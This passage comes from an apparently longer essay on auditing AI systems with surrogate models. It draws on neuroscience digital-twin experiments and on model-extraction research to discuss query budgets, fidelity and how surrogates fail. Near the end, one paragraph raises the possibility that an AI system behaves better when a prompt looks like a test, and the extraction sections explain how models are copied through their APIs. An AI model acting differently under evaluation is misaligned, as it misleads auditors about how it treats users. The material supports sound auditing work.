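xₜ₊₁ = Bₜ(xₜ + η · ¼ Σₖ ∇r̂ₖ(xₜ)).

Here η is the step size and r̂ₖ is the prediction of network k, one of four that the researchers trained from different random starting points. Averaging the four gradients makes the search less likely to follow a quirk of any one network. Bₜ blurs the image after each step, heavily at first and then less, because such gradients tend to add fine-grained noise. Searches from different starting images arrived at much the same result.

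On later days, the researchers showed the mice the finished images and recorded from the same neurons, which they found again with a three-dimensional scan of the tissue. In the main test, a mouse saw 150 most exciting inputs and 150 comparison images, 20 times each and in random order. All the images had the same average brightness and contrast, so none could produce a stronger response just by being brighter or having more contrast.

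The network predicted the neurons' responses well. Across the 150 designed images, the correlation between a neuron's predicted and observed responses averaged 0.68. The neurons also responded consistently more to images designed for them than to images designed for other neurons.

### How the designed images compared

Walker and Sinz tested the most exciting inputs against four alternatives. The first was the linear receptive field, the image that would excite a neuron most if the neuron simply added up light and dark with fixed weights. The second was a Gabor filter, a patch of parallel stripes that fades out at the edges, which many neuroscientists thought was the ideal stimulus for V1. The third and fourth used the best of 5,000 new photographs for each neuron, cropped to the size and position of the most exciting input in the third and whole in the fourth. Only one of the five mice took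 part in the last three comparisons.

| Comparison image | Neurons tested | Most exciting input stronger | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor filter | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Same photograph, whole | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The designed images did better overall in all four comparisons, though not for every neuron. Each kind of photograph did significantly better than the designed images for 11 neurons. If neurons responded equally to both images, a test at the usual 5% level would wrongly show a stronger response to the comparison image one time in forty, or for about four neurons in 150. The search had therefore probably missed the best image for a few of the 11.

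The comparison images also depended on the surrogate, which Walker and Sinz used to pick the best Gabor filter and the best photograph for each neuron. If the surrogate ranked the photographs wrongly, the mouse may never have seen the one that would have excited the neuron most. The last three comparisons therefore show only that a free search on the surrogate usually beats a restricted search on the same surrogate.

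The neurons were not typical either. The researchers considered only those in the top half for consistency and in the top 30% for how well both the network and a linear version of it predicted their responses. After dropping neurons that were too close together, they had between 206 and 346 left in each mouse. From these they took the 150 for which the network outperformed the linear version by the most. This choice favours the most exciting input in the comparison with the linear receptive field. An auditor who tested only the behaviours that her surrogate predicts best would likewise get results that favour the surrogate.

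Despite these reservations, the loop found images that the older methods would have missed. The most exciting inputs contained sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, which no Gabor filter has. Randomly chosen photographs would rarely have been as effective. The network predicted that only 1.6% of the 5,000 photographs would produce more than half the response to the most exciting input, and that only two (0.04%) would produce more than three quarters.

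### Different images with the same effect

A neuron's single most exciting image does not show which of its details matter. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) searched digital twins for sets of images that excite the same neuron. Each set had 20 images, as different from one another as possible, and the twin had to predict that each would produce at least 85% of the response to the neuron's most exciting image. In 500 neurons from eight mice, these "varied exciting inputs" produced 75% of that response on average, so they did excite the neurons, though less than the twin predicted.

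Ding and colleagues tested whether the varied inputs excited a neuron simply because they were close to its most exciting input. They made two sets of comparison images that were closer to the most exciting input, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied inputs. One set altered the most exciting input in random directions, and the other came from photographs. In 318 neurons, the two sets produced only 55% and 63%, respectively, of the response to the varied inputs. The twin had evidently learned which changes have little effect on a neuron's response, since smaller changes in other directions reduced the response more.

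For many neurons, one part of the image stayed the same across the set of varied inputs, while the other part showed different pieces of a single texture. Ding and colleagues used this structure to make new images, copying the fixed part from the most exciting input and filling the rest with random pieces of the texture. These images produced 86% of the response to the varied inputs, compared with 31% for images that used texture throughout.

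The researchers went further than finding strong stimuli. They used the surrogate to arrive at a rule, made new images that followed it, and used the neurons' responses to test it against a simpler rule.

Ding and colleagues also repeated the search with other starting images, another search method and another network design, and obtained similar sets each time. These checks require no stimulus presentations to the animal, and they make it unlikely that the structure is specific to one network. They cannot rule out an error that all the networks learned from the same recordings, so the tests in the animal are stronger evidence. A network fitted to the predictions of another twin, built on a 2025 foundation model of mouse visual cortex, also yielded varied inputs that reached 80% of the response to the most exciting input.

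Most of the tested neurons had unusually varied sets. But the researchers also tested neurons chosen at random from the 79% of recorded neurons that were reliable and well predicted, and the findings held there too. This sample was much broader than the one in the 2019 experiment.

### Sentences that excite or quiet the language network

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, extended the method from mice and images to people and sentences. They targeted the language network, a group of areas, mainly in the left half of the brain, that respond to spoken and written language. They measured its activity with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen.

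Their surrogate was part stand-in and part fitted model. They ran each sentence through GPT2-XL, an openly available language model, and recorded the activations φ(s) of one of its middle layers at the end of the sentence. Five people read 1,000 varied sentences of six words in the scanner. The researchers then chose weights w to minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · φ(sᵢ))² + λ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is the average response to sentence i and the second term keeps the weights small, so that they do not simply fit noise. GPT2-XL itself stayed as it was, and the brain data determined only the weights. An auditor who can afford a thousand queries to a large language model could build a surrogate in the same way on top of an open one.

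Tuckute and colleagues used this surrogate to rank about 1.8 million sentences from nine collections of text. They took the 250 with the highest predicted responses, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and the 250 with the lowest, such as "We were sitting on the couch." Three new people then read these sentences mixed in with the original 1,000. Compared with the original sentences, those with high predictions raised the response by 85.7% and those with low predictions lowered it by 97.5%. The predictions thus held for both new sentences and new people.

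The surrogate achieved this with modest accuracy. For the 1,000 ordinary sentences, its predictions correlated at only 0.30 with the new readers' responses, so they accounted for about 9% of the variation. Much of the rest was noise in the scans and differences between people. A surrogate this rough would be of little use for estimating the response to a particular sentence, but it was accurate enough to find the extremes among 1.8 million. This supports the claim of Hartmann and colleagues that choosing queries requires a less accurate surrogate than copying the target's scores does.

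The size of the effect was less stable than its direction. When four more people read most of the same sentences, arranged in blocks of one type, the high group of sentences raised the response by only 12.9% and the low group reduced it by 56.6%.

Tuckute and colleagues also tried to write new sentences by gradient, starting with a random sentence and altering it step by step to raise or lower the predicted response. In two people, the sentences meant to raise the response increased it by 57%, but the ones meant to lower it failed. Many of the altered sentences read like lists of words. The surrogate had learned only from real sentences, so the search had moved outside its training data, as it did in the loan audit.

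### Choosing where to stimulate a monkey's brain

In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) used a surrogate to plan electrical stimulation of the brain. They hope such planning will eventually help blind people see whole objects through implants, since today's implants produce only simple shapes. Two macaques had grids of electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, an area that responds to complex objects such as faces. On each trial, a monkey saw an image and chose which of two alternatives matched it. On some trials, the researchers also passed a small current through one electrode to push the monkey's choice towards one of the alternatives.

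The surrogate was an image-recognition network whose units lie on a simulated sheet of cortex, with similar units close together. The researchers recorded the monkeys' responses to 4,000 images and placed a simulated grid of electrodes where the network's responses matched them best. They modelled the effect of the current on a unit at distance d from the electrode as

Δr(d) = min(r₀ + γf, r_max) · e^(−d/λ),

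where r₀ is a baseline firing rate, f the frequency of the pulses, γ a gain factor, r_max a ceiling on the firing rate, and λ a distance that grows with the current. They took the values from earlier stimulation experiments. After trying many electrodes and image sequences in simulation, they tested the most promising combinations on the monkeys.

The results are weaker than those for images and sentences. In the first experiment, combinations with larger predicted effects tended to have larger observed effects, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.53 in the two monkeys, but stimulation did not shift the choices significantly overall. In the second experiment, stimulation did shift the choices (p = 0.043), but the correlation with the predictions fell to 0.09. Only one monkey took part, because the other's implant had deteriorated.

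Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge that they had no time to test randomly chosen electrodes and images. Without that baseline, the second experiment does not show that the model was responsible for the shift. The researchers had designed each image sequence around the feature that its electrode's site responds to, so stimulation might have pushed the choices in the intended direction even at sites that the model ranked low.

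### Evolving images on the neuron itself

Other researchers use no surrogate and guide the search directly by the neuron's firing. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, did this in the inferior temporal cortex of six macaques. They used an image generator, a network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Each experiment began with 40 random textures, and each picture was scored by the number of spikes it evoked in the neuron. The next generation consisted of the ten best codes, unchanged, and 30 new ones that a genetic algorithm made by mixing and mutating high-scoring codes. The experiment continued for as long as the monkey was willing to look at the screen, which was one to three hours, or up to 250 generations.

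The neurons' responses to the evolving images changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, nearly always by growing stronger. The evolved images were also compared with reference pictures, which included faces, bodies and places. The best responses to the two kinds of image differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the evolved images produced the stronger response in 24 of these. In the other experiment, the site responded slightly more to photographs of the animals' daily caretaker in a protective mask and gown.

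The highest of several thousand noisy measurements is partly luck, so the top score in the search overstates how strongly the neuron responds to that image. Ponce and colleagues addressed this for one neuron by retesting it two days later with the best image from each generation and 2,550 natural images, each shown at least ten times. Images from late generations still drew larger responses than those from early ones. Independent runs on this neuron on different days also produced similar images, each with a brown object below a smaller pink or brown shape.

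The generator determines what such a search can find. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) compared pairs of searches on the same site, one with a generator that favours textures and one with a generator that produces realistic objects. In V1, all ten texture searches raised the firing rate significantly and none of the ten object searches did. In V4, further along the visual pathway, 37 of 38 texture searches and 20 of 38 object searches did. In the posterior part of the inferior temporal cortex, the counts were nearly equal, at 67 of 106 for textures and 65 of 106 for objects. A researcher with only the object generator might have concluded that V1 neurons cannot guide such a search. An auditor who evolves prompts with a generator of fluent English could likewise miss a failure that only garbled text triggers.

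Even with a suitable generator, the search may not find the best image. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, checked this on units in artificial networks, where they could run many more tests. With 10,000 presentations, the genetic algorithm usually found an image that activated the unit more strongly than any of over 1.4 million photographs. But in the later layers of one network, searches that started from the photographs that activated the unit most reached higher activations than searches that started from those that activated it least, so the second group had not reached the maximum. Adding random noise like that in real neurons also lowered the final activations.

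### What each method costs

The table compares the presentations that the researchers needed before any final test.

| Experiment | Presentations | What they bought |
|---|---|---|
| Walker and Sinz | 6,000 per mouse | A surrogate for over 2,000 neurons |
| Tuckute and colleagues | 1,000 for each of five people | A surrogate for the average language network |
| Ponce and colleagues | Up to 10,000 | One search at one site |
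| Wang and Ponce | About 250 to 400 in V1, 550 to 900 in inferior temporal cortex | Most of the gain from one texture search at one site |

The last row uses the average number of generations that successful searches took to reach 80% of their total gain, with 25 to 40 images per generation.

Walker and Sinz tested 150 neurons in each mouse, so fitting the surrogate took 40 presentations per neuron, and verifying each most exciting input took another 20. A direct search in V1 took several times as many per neuron. But the surrogate's advantage depends on recording thousands of neurons at once. If Walker and Sinz had wanted the best image for a single neuron, fitting the surrogate would still have taken 6,000 presentations, while a direct search might have found the image in a few hundred. The comparison is rough, because the direct searches were in monkeys and used a different recording method,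 and none of these researchers ran both a direct search and a surrogate-based search to completion on the same neurons.

An auditor usually has one target. If she has only one question about it, such as which prompt most raises the probability of a forbidden answer, she may do better to search on the target directly. Xiao and Kreiman describe the same choice in attacks on AI systems. Some researchers have argued that direct attacks need fewer queries than attacks through a substitute model, and that they don't depend on an attack transferring from the substitute to the target.

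A surrogate saves more experimental time as the number of questions grows. Ding and colleagues used the same kind of recording session to find the most exciting inputs, the varied sets and the textures, and to screen 41 million pieces of photographs for images with the same effect. Showing all those pieces to a mouse at the pace of the experiment would have taken more than a year without a break. A direct search has to start again for each new goal, but its results can be reused. Wang and Ponce fitted models to the responses from each of their searches and used the models to generate further images that brought out the features the neuron responded to.

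A direct search isn't affected by a surrogate's errors, because the target scores every image, but noise or changes in the target during the search can distort its results. Ponce and colleagues kept showing the reference pictures throughout, and found that the response to them had changed significantly in 15 of the 46 experiments. An auditor could likewise repeat a few fixed queries to detect whether the provider updates the system during the audit.

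### What makes the evidence convincing

The strength of these experiments depends heavily on their comparisons. Walker and Sinz compared their images with the best photograph and the best Gabor filter they could find. This was a harder test than using random photographs, which their images would have beaten almost every time because so few came close. Ding and colleagues compared theirs with images that should have done better if only closeness to the most exciting input mattered. For an auditor, beating random prompts is a similarly easy test. A fairer one would give an experienced tester the same number of queries and see whether the surrogate's prompts uncover more failures than the tester's own.

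The final tests also took place on the target, using responses that had not been used for fitting or searching. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (2026), by Lad, Franke and colleagues, instead tested its images on a digital twin. The team used the twin to find the images that most and least excite neurons in macaque V1 and V4, had a language model summarise each neuron's preferences in words, and generated new images from the summaries. For 96.1% of V4 neurons, the same twin predicted that the new images would drive responses above the 95th percentile for natural images. This is good evidence that words can capture what the twin has learned. However, if the twin is wrong about a neuron, the summary will repeat the mistake and the test will confirm it.

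Finally, the researchers committed to predictions before they saw the results. Walker and Sinz prepared their images, and Tuckute and colleagues their sentences, before the test sessions began, so nobody could adjust them to suit the responses. Ding and colleagues also specified a figure, 85%, so they could tell that the twin's prediction was ten points too high. Mehrer and colleagues measured success in two ways, and each of their experiments succeeded on one measure and failed on the other. Using two measures gives an experiment two chances to succeed by luck, so it is important to say beforehand which one counts.

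An auditor can do the same with almost no extra work. Before sending a verification query, she writes down the answer her surrogate predicts and the largest error she would accept.

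## Experiments on neurons: where digital twins fail

Digital twins have helped researchers find images that strongly excite neurons, but they predict responses to such images much less accurately than responses to ordinary ones. Ren and Bashivan (2024) measured this gap in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* They used V4 recordings from three macaques shown two kinds of image. The 640 naturalistic images each showed an object, such as a chair or a boat, at a random size and position on an unrelated photographic background. The synthetic images were abstract patterns of curves and textures.

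An earlier team, which included Bashivan, had made the synthetic images by searching a surrogate. It fitted a model of each recording site on top of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and altered images until the models predicted a strong response at one site and, in some cases, weak responses at the others. An auditor searching a surrogate would produce similar inputs.

Ren and Bashivan built twins from 38 networks, most of which had learned to recognise objects. They left each network unchanged and fitted a weighted sum of its units' activity to each neuron's responses to naturalistic images. They then tested the twins on other naturalistic images and on the synthetic ones. The table shows the results for ResNet50, a widely used network, on neurons that responded consistently when the same image was repeated.

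| Correlation between predicted and recorded responses | Neurons, naturalistic images | Neurons, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | 85% | 38% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 15% | 22% |
| Below 0.4 | 0% | 40% |

A correlation of 0.6 means the predictions account for 36% of the variation in a neuron's responses, and 0.4 means 16%. Every network scored lower on synthetic images (0.35 to 0.61) than on naturalistic ones (0.68 to 0.84).

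Ren and Bashivan also fitted the ResNet50 twin to the synthetic images instead of the naturalistic ones. It then predicted responses to synthetic images better, but almost none of this accuracy carried over to naturalistic images. The network evidently had features that could predict either kind of response, but the weights that worked for one kind of image failed for the other. An auditor's surrogate fitted only to strange prompts might likewise fail to predict how the target responds to ordinary ones.

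### What a search loses

A search tends to move toward inputs unlike those in the data, as it did in the loan audit, so a test on ordinary inputs can overstate what the search will achieve. Suppose predicted and actual responses are jointly normal, each measured in standard deviations from its average. If their correlation is r and the twin predicts a response of z, the actual response will average rz, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

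If a digital twin predicts a response of 3 to an image and its predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with actual responses, the actual response will average 2.4 and has a 75% chance of exceeding 2. With a correlation of 0.4, it will average only 1.2 and has a 19% chance of exceeding 2. A researcher who measured a correlation of 0.8 on ordinary images, then searched in a region where it was 0.4, would expect twice the response she got, on average. Even so, a random image has only a 2.3% chance of exceeding 2, so an image chosen using the less accurate twin is still about eight times as likely to do so. This advantage disappears as the correlation approaches zero, and an auditor cannot tell from a test on ordinary inputs whether that has happened.

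### Picking a better surrogate

Ren and Bashivan found that how well a network recognised objects did not significantly predict how well its twin would do on either naturalistic or synthetic images. This held whether they scored the network on ordinary photographs, artistic renditions, deliberately difficult photographs, sketches or corrupted images. More training images did not help either. A network trained on about a million labelled photographs made a better twin than one trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

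Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small alterations designed to fool it, looked more promising. The five best networks on synthetic images had all been trained this way. However, moderate alterations worked better than very small or large ones, and a network's measured resistance to attack did not predict its score on synthetic images.

Combining twins by averaging over several layers of several networks raised the score slightly compared with the best single network, by 3.3% on naturalistic images and 1.6% on synthetic ones. The networks tended to predict the same neurons poorly, which suggests that they share some failings.

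Fidelity on held-out queries, the natural measure for choosing among surrogates, can miss large differences between them. For many neurons, the first layer of ResNet50 predicted responses to naturalistic images almost as well as the best layer, but later layers often did much better on synthetic images. Twins with nearly equal scores for a neuron could also predict quite different responses to individual images. If two surrogates score equally well, an auditor can compare their predictions without querying the target and look for inputs on which they disagree. At least one surrogate must be wrong about each of these inputs, so the auditor can then send some of them to the target.

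### The reply from scale

More recordings seem to help, although more photographs did not. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the responses of about 66,000 neurons in eight mice to more than 900 minutes of natural video. The network used the same core, its largest part, for all the mice, and smaller parts to account for each mouse's eye position and behaviour and each neuron's preferences. To model a new mouse, they froze the core and fitted only the smaller parts.

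The team tested the model in four new mice on natural video and on five kinds of stimulus that it had never used in training: still photographs, drifting Gabor patches, flashing dots, moving noise textures and fields of moving dots. It corrected the scores for noise,

CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max,

where CC_abs is the correlation between predicted and average recorded responses, and CC_max is the highest correlation that a perfect model could reach given how much the neuron varies from one repeat to the next. If noise limits even a perfect model to 0.75, for example, a correlation of 0.45 gives a score of 0.6.

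| Test and median score reached | Video needed without the shared core | Video needed with the shared core |
|---|---|---|
| Natural video, 0.65 | More than 60 minutes | Less than 30 minutes |
| Drifting Gabor patches, 0.55 | More than 60 minutes | 16 minutes |

The shared core improved accuracy on all the new kinds of stimulus, but responses to them remained harder to predict than responses to video. A model built from one mouse's recordings, using about the same amount of video for each test, scored 0.65 on other videos and only 0.55 on Gabor patches. Squaring these scores shows that the model explained roughly 42% and 30% of the variation that a perfect model could explain.

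Some of the model's estimates were still very accurate. Wang and colleagues compared each neuron's preferred orientation in the model with the one they measured in the mouse. The median difference was 4 degrees for the 11% of neurons with the strongest orientation preference in the model, and 7 degrees under a looser cut-off that included 43% of neurons. The researchers chose these neurons by their tuning in the model, which suggests that auditors can sometimes tell from a surrogate, without further queries, which of its estimates to trust.

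This only partly answers Ren and Bashivan. The two teams studied different species and brain areas. Scientists also designed the dots and Gabor patches without reference to any model, so these stimuli did not exploit the model's errors the way stimuli found by a model-based search do. The foundation model also covers only mice passively watching a screen.

The quality of the core limits what further data can achieve. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, pools results from ten studies of twins. The share of explainable variation that a twin captures follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of recording time. By extrapolation, capturing 80% would take about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4. A single session with removable probes lasts 3 to 4 hours at most. In nearly all these studies, the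 test stimuli resembled the training stimuli, so these recording times are optimistic for a search.

In simulations, Mineault and colleagues then gave the twin a core that lacked some of the features the neuron responds to. The curve became

share explained = R² · σ(a log t + b log R² + c),

where R² is the share that the core can capture at best, t is the recording time, σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and a, b and c are constants. If R² is 0.6, the twin never explains more than 60%, however long the recording. An auditor whose surrogate stops improving as she adds queries may therefore need a different kind of surrogate instead of a larger budget.

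### Conclusions drawn on the twin alone

Some neuroscientists now draw conclusions about the brain from images they have shown only to a twin. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke et al., 2026) argues that many neurons in V1 and V4 respond to two distinct features, one that raises the neuron's firing above its resting rate and one that lowers it. To find these features, the team screened 1.2 million photographs on twins of macaque neurons and used the twins' gradients to generate other images.

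The first of the team's two checks compared the twins' predictions with recorded responses to a small test set of 75 images for V1 and 150 for V4. For neurons with a raised resting rate and graded responses, the image with the highest predicted response usually produced one of the strongest recorded responses, and the image with the lowest usually produced one of the weakest. For neurons that stay nearly silent most of the time, choosing the image with the lowest predicted response was no better than choosing one at random.

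This is good evidence about the test images, but the claim concerns far more extreme ones. The top test image is 1 in 75, while the ten photographs that the twins predicted would most excite each neuron came from 1.2 million, or 1 in 120,000, and nobody showed the monkeys those ten.

In the second check, Karantzas and colleagues passed the chosen images to other models with different starting weights or a different design, and these also predicted extreme responses. The team takes this as confirmation that the preferences belong to the neurons and are not artefacts of one model. The agreement makes a quirk of a single network unlikely, but all the models learned from recordings of the same neurons, as in the repeated searches by Ding and colleagues.

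Karantzas and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is its reliance on twins. They note that earlier experiments in living animals confirmed that images chosen using twins excite neurons, but acknowledge that researchers have hardly tested whether images chosen this way can also suppress them, which is the newer half of their claim. Their twins met the required accuracy for 98% of V1 neurons but only 52% of V4 neurons, and they excluded the rest.

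Lad and colleagues tested their verbal descriptions only on a twin, but they included a useful control. Images made from the descriptions drove 96.1% of V4 neurons in the twin above the 95th percentile. Random photographs, shifted and rotated for the best effect, did so for only 8.8%, so the shifting and rotating cannot account for the higher figure.

Researchers cannot always return to the target to check a surrogate's predictions. Wang and colleagues also modeled a mouse whose brain an allied project had sliced for electron microscopy. Scientists can keep testing new stimuli on that model for years, but they can never check the results on the mouse. An auditor would be in the same position if a provider withdrew a system halfway through an audit. She could still report what her surrogate predicts, but she should label it as a prediction.

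Conclusions about a target's inner workings need even more caution. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight twins on the same recordings from mouse V1, changing only the part of the network that processes images. Two twins predicted the neurons' activity almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each twin's internal activity to identify which of eight orientations a grating had. It was right 78% of the time for one twin and 61% for the other.

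Twins that predicted better tended to do better on such tests, though Lima and colleagues compared only eight designs from one family. Still, an auditor who examined a surrogate's internals to learn why the target behaves as it does might get a different answer from another surrogate with the same fidelity. She could repeat the analysis on several surrogates and set aside any explanation that appears in only one, but would still have to test the remaining explanations on the target.

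### What neuroscientists propose

In a roadmap mainly about using brain data to make AI systems safer, Mineault and colleagues make several proposals that concern the weaknesses of digital twins. They propose closed-loop recordings of how neurons respond to adversarial stimuli, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, so that researchers could train twins on these responses. They also propose that researchers routinely report how well each twin copes with adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs, and the highest accuracy its core could reach with unlimited data.

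One of the roadmap's simulations illustrates why ordinary examples may not be enough. Mineault and colleagues trained a small "teacher" network to resist adversarial attacks, then trained "student" networks on its answers. With the smallest training set, a student trained only on the teacher's labels for ordinary examples classified 45% of inputs correctly under attack. A student that also matched the teacher's internal activity reached 62%, and one trained on adversarial examples reached 68%.

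An auditor with only black-box access is in the same position as the first student's trainer, so her surrogate may have weaknesses that the target lacks. Following the roadmap, she could send the target some of the inputs that fool her surrogate and add the target's answers to her data. She could also report fidelity separately for ordinary inputs and for inputs that her searches produced.

### How far the comparison with AI systems holds

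The auditor's clearest advantage over the neuroscientist is lower noise. In Ren and Bashivan's data, each image was shown 31 to 51 times and the responses were averaged. At that rate, 640 images take roughly 20,000 to 33,000 presentations. If a loan model always returns the same score for the same application, an auditor can use 20,000 queries to test 20,000 different applications. A chatbot that picks its words at random is noisier. If it refuses a request half the time, a refusal rate estimated from 40 repeats still has a standard error of 8 percentage points. Log-probabilities can remove much of this noise if the provider supplies them.

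An auditor may have fewer responses to work with than a neuroscientist, even though she can send many queries in parallel around the clock, while a monkey stops looking at the screen after a few hours. Karantzas and colleagues collected up to 20,000 responses per neuron, twenty times the budget of 1,000 calls in Hartmann and colleagues' example. Neuroscientists also record many neurons at once, so each image provides hundreds or thousands of responses for training a shared core. An auditor could do something similar by training one core on the answers of many AI systems and fitting a small part of it to each new target. How many queries this would save depends on whether AI systems resemble one another as closely as the visual systems of mice do.

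A fixed version of an AI model is more stable than a neuron, whose responses can change as the animal tires, moves its eyes or becomes more alert. Wang and colleagues had to model eye position, pupil size and running, although leaving out either of the two modules for these reduced accuracy by less than 3%. The AI model's stability lasts only until the provider changes the system. Neuroscientists can identify a neuron on a later day by its place in the tissue, but an auditor may have only a version name and her own repeated queries to tell whether the model is still the same.

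A language model's output is much harder to predict than a neuron's. In most of these experiments, the twin had to predict one number per neuron, the strength of its response, whereas a chatbot can answer a question with any of an enormous number of texts. To fit a simple surrogate, the auditor must first turn each text into a number, perhaps by having a classifier rate how harmful it is, and the classifier will add its own errors. Yes-or-no answers do not need this step, so the neuron experiments are a better guide to audits of loan decisions than to audits of open-ended conversation.

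Text is also harder to search than images because words cannot be changed by tiny amounts. A search over images can adjust the brightness of a pixel slightly and follow the gradient. In text, a single added "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, so the answer to one prompt may be a poor guide to the answer to a similar one. The difficulty does not come from the number of possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 prompts of 20 words, far fewer than the 2^10,000 pictures possible on a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels.

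Words can also be too coarse to describe what a target responds to. Lad and colleagues' descriptions of the features that suppress a neuron worked for 97.6% of the V4 neurons they tested but only 56.6% of the V1 neurons, which respond to simple properties such as the exact angle and spacing of stripes. If an auditor has a language model summarise what her surrogate's worst prompts have in common, the summary could omit a trigger that depends on exact spelling or punctuation.

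Finally, an AI system may react to being tested, and the neuron experiments do not show how to handle this. A mouse's alertness affects its neurons, but the mouse does not change its behaviour in order to pass a test. If an AI system behaves better whenever a prompt looks like a test, the auditor's surrogate will learn the better behaviour. If her verification queries also look like tests, the target's answers will match the surrogate's predictions, and she will draw false conclusions about how the system treats its users. Searches make this more likely because the inputs they produce often look unnatural. The auditor can reduce the risk by rewriting the prompts she finds as ordinary requests and by drawing some verification queries from real conversations.

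## Model extraction experiments: how closely a copy matches its target

Researchers who study model extraction, the copying of an AI model through its answers, often train the target themselves, so they can compare it directly with the copy. A neuroscientist cannot read off the function that a neuron computes, so she can check a digital twin only by showing the neuron more pictures. Most extraction researchers write about theft, but their experiments also measure how much a given number of queries reveals about the target.

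### Solving for the model

For the simplest targets, a few dozen queries reveal everything. A logistic regression with d inputs computes the probability p of a "yes" from

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b.

The model has d + 1 unknowns, the weights w and the constant b. If the target returns p, each query gives the investigator one linear equation, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for w and b.

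Suppose a lender's model has two inputs, income in tens of thousands (x₁) and the number of missed payments (x₂). An applicant with no income and no missed payments has a 26.9% chance of approval, which is a log-odds of −1, so b = −1. With an income of 40,000, the chance is 73.1%, a log-odds of 1, so w₁ = 0.5. Adding one missed payment lowers the chance to 50%, a log-odds of 0, so w₂ = −1. The investigator can now predict every other answer. For example, an applicant with an income of 60,000 and three missed payments has a log-odds of −1 + 3 − 3 = −1. Not every set of three queries would work. If the third applicant had earned 80,000 and missed no payments, the answer would have confirmed w₁ but left w₂ unknown.

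Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied logistic regressions trained on a range of datasets. They needed 41 queries per model on average and 113 at most. The copies made the same decisions as their targets on every input tested, and their probabilities differed from the targets' by less than a billionth.

A copy this good would show an auditor any flaw in the target, provided that the target is a logistic regression. Suppose the bank's model in the loan audit is a logistic regression with an added penalty for self-employed people over 60. It has 31 inputs, so the auditor sends 32 applications, a blank one and 31 that each change a single entry. None of them has both traits, so solving the equations gives a copy that fits all 32 results exactly but lacks the penalty. She needs further queries to test the assumption. A quarter of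 random applications combine the two traits, so ten random applications would miss the penalty only about 6% of the time.

### When the target returns only decisions

If the lender returns only "approve" or "refuse", the investigator can take an applicant with no missed payments and bisect the incomes between 0 and 100,000. Ten queries locate the threshold, 20,000, to within 100. Ten more show that an applicant with one missed payment needs 40,000. These two points determine the boundary between approval and refusal, along which each missed payment raises the required income by 20,000.

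After twenty queries, she can predict almost every decision but none of the probabilities. If the lender multiplied w₁, w₂ and b by ten, every decision would stay the same, but the applicant with a 73.1% chance would now have a 99.995% chance. An auditor who sees only a system's decisions therefore cannot detect a penalty that lowers the chance of approval without changing the decision.

In the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, a search of this kind took about 2,050 queries on average, fifty times as many as solving equations. A closed loop needed fewer queries. They fitted a surrogate, sent the target the inputs on which the surrogate was least certain, and refitted the surrogate. After 827 queries on average, the copy agreed with the target on more than 99% of tested inputs.

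### Which inputs the agreement covers

Tramèr and colleagues measured how often a copy agreed with its target on held-out data and on inputs drawn uniformly from everything the target accepts. When they used 1,112 queries to copy a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters, the copy matched the original on 98.2% of the held-out data but only 94.3% of the uniform inputs. With ten times as many queries, both figures were above 99.9%.

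A copy can also match its target better on random inputs than on real ones. One copy of a decision tree that classifies email as spam matched the tree on every uniformly random input tested but on only 87.2% of real emails. The random inputs probably all fell into a few branches of the tree, while the real emails were spread over many more. An auditor who tested that copy only on random inputs would have concluded that it always agreed with the original.

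Rare behaviour is otherwise relatively easy to find in decision trees. The services in this study returned a confidence score with each decision, and the score often identified the leaf, or end point, that the input had reached. An investigator can trace every rule, including those that apply to almost nobody, by changing one feature of the input at a time and noting where the leaf changes. A tree with 318 leaves, trained on tax data, took 29,609 queries to copy exactly. The method can fail where two leaves return the same decision and score, because the investigator can't tell when the input has moved from one to the other.

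The same paper gives an example of when a surrogate saves queries. An earlier team had used about 20,600 queries per person to reconstruct a recognisable face by searching directly on a face-recognition model. Tramèr and colleagues first fitted a surrogate with 41,216 queries and then ran the search on that. This would have taken twice as many queries as the direct search for one face but about a twentieth as many for all 40 people in the data, which is the same trade-off that the neuroscientists faced.

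### How close training can bring a copy

Larger neural networks have too many unknowns to solve for with a simple system of equations, so researchers trained "substitute" networks on the target's answers and used them to develop attacks. Jagielski and colleagues, who made the distinction between accuracy and fidelity that the loan example illustrated, tested how closely a network trained this way can match its target.

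One experiment targeted an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs. The researchers sent it about 1.3 million images from ImageNet, a public collection, and trained a copy on its answers. The copy's fidelity was 96.2% on a lenient measure that considers the five most likely labels. But a network of the same design, trained on ImageNet's own labels without querying the target, reached 95.1%. Two competent models of the same task agree on most inputs anyway, so a fidelity figure means little unless the auditor also reports the figure for a comparable model trained without the target's answers.

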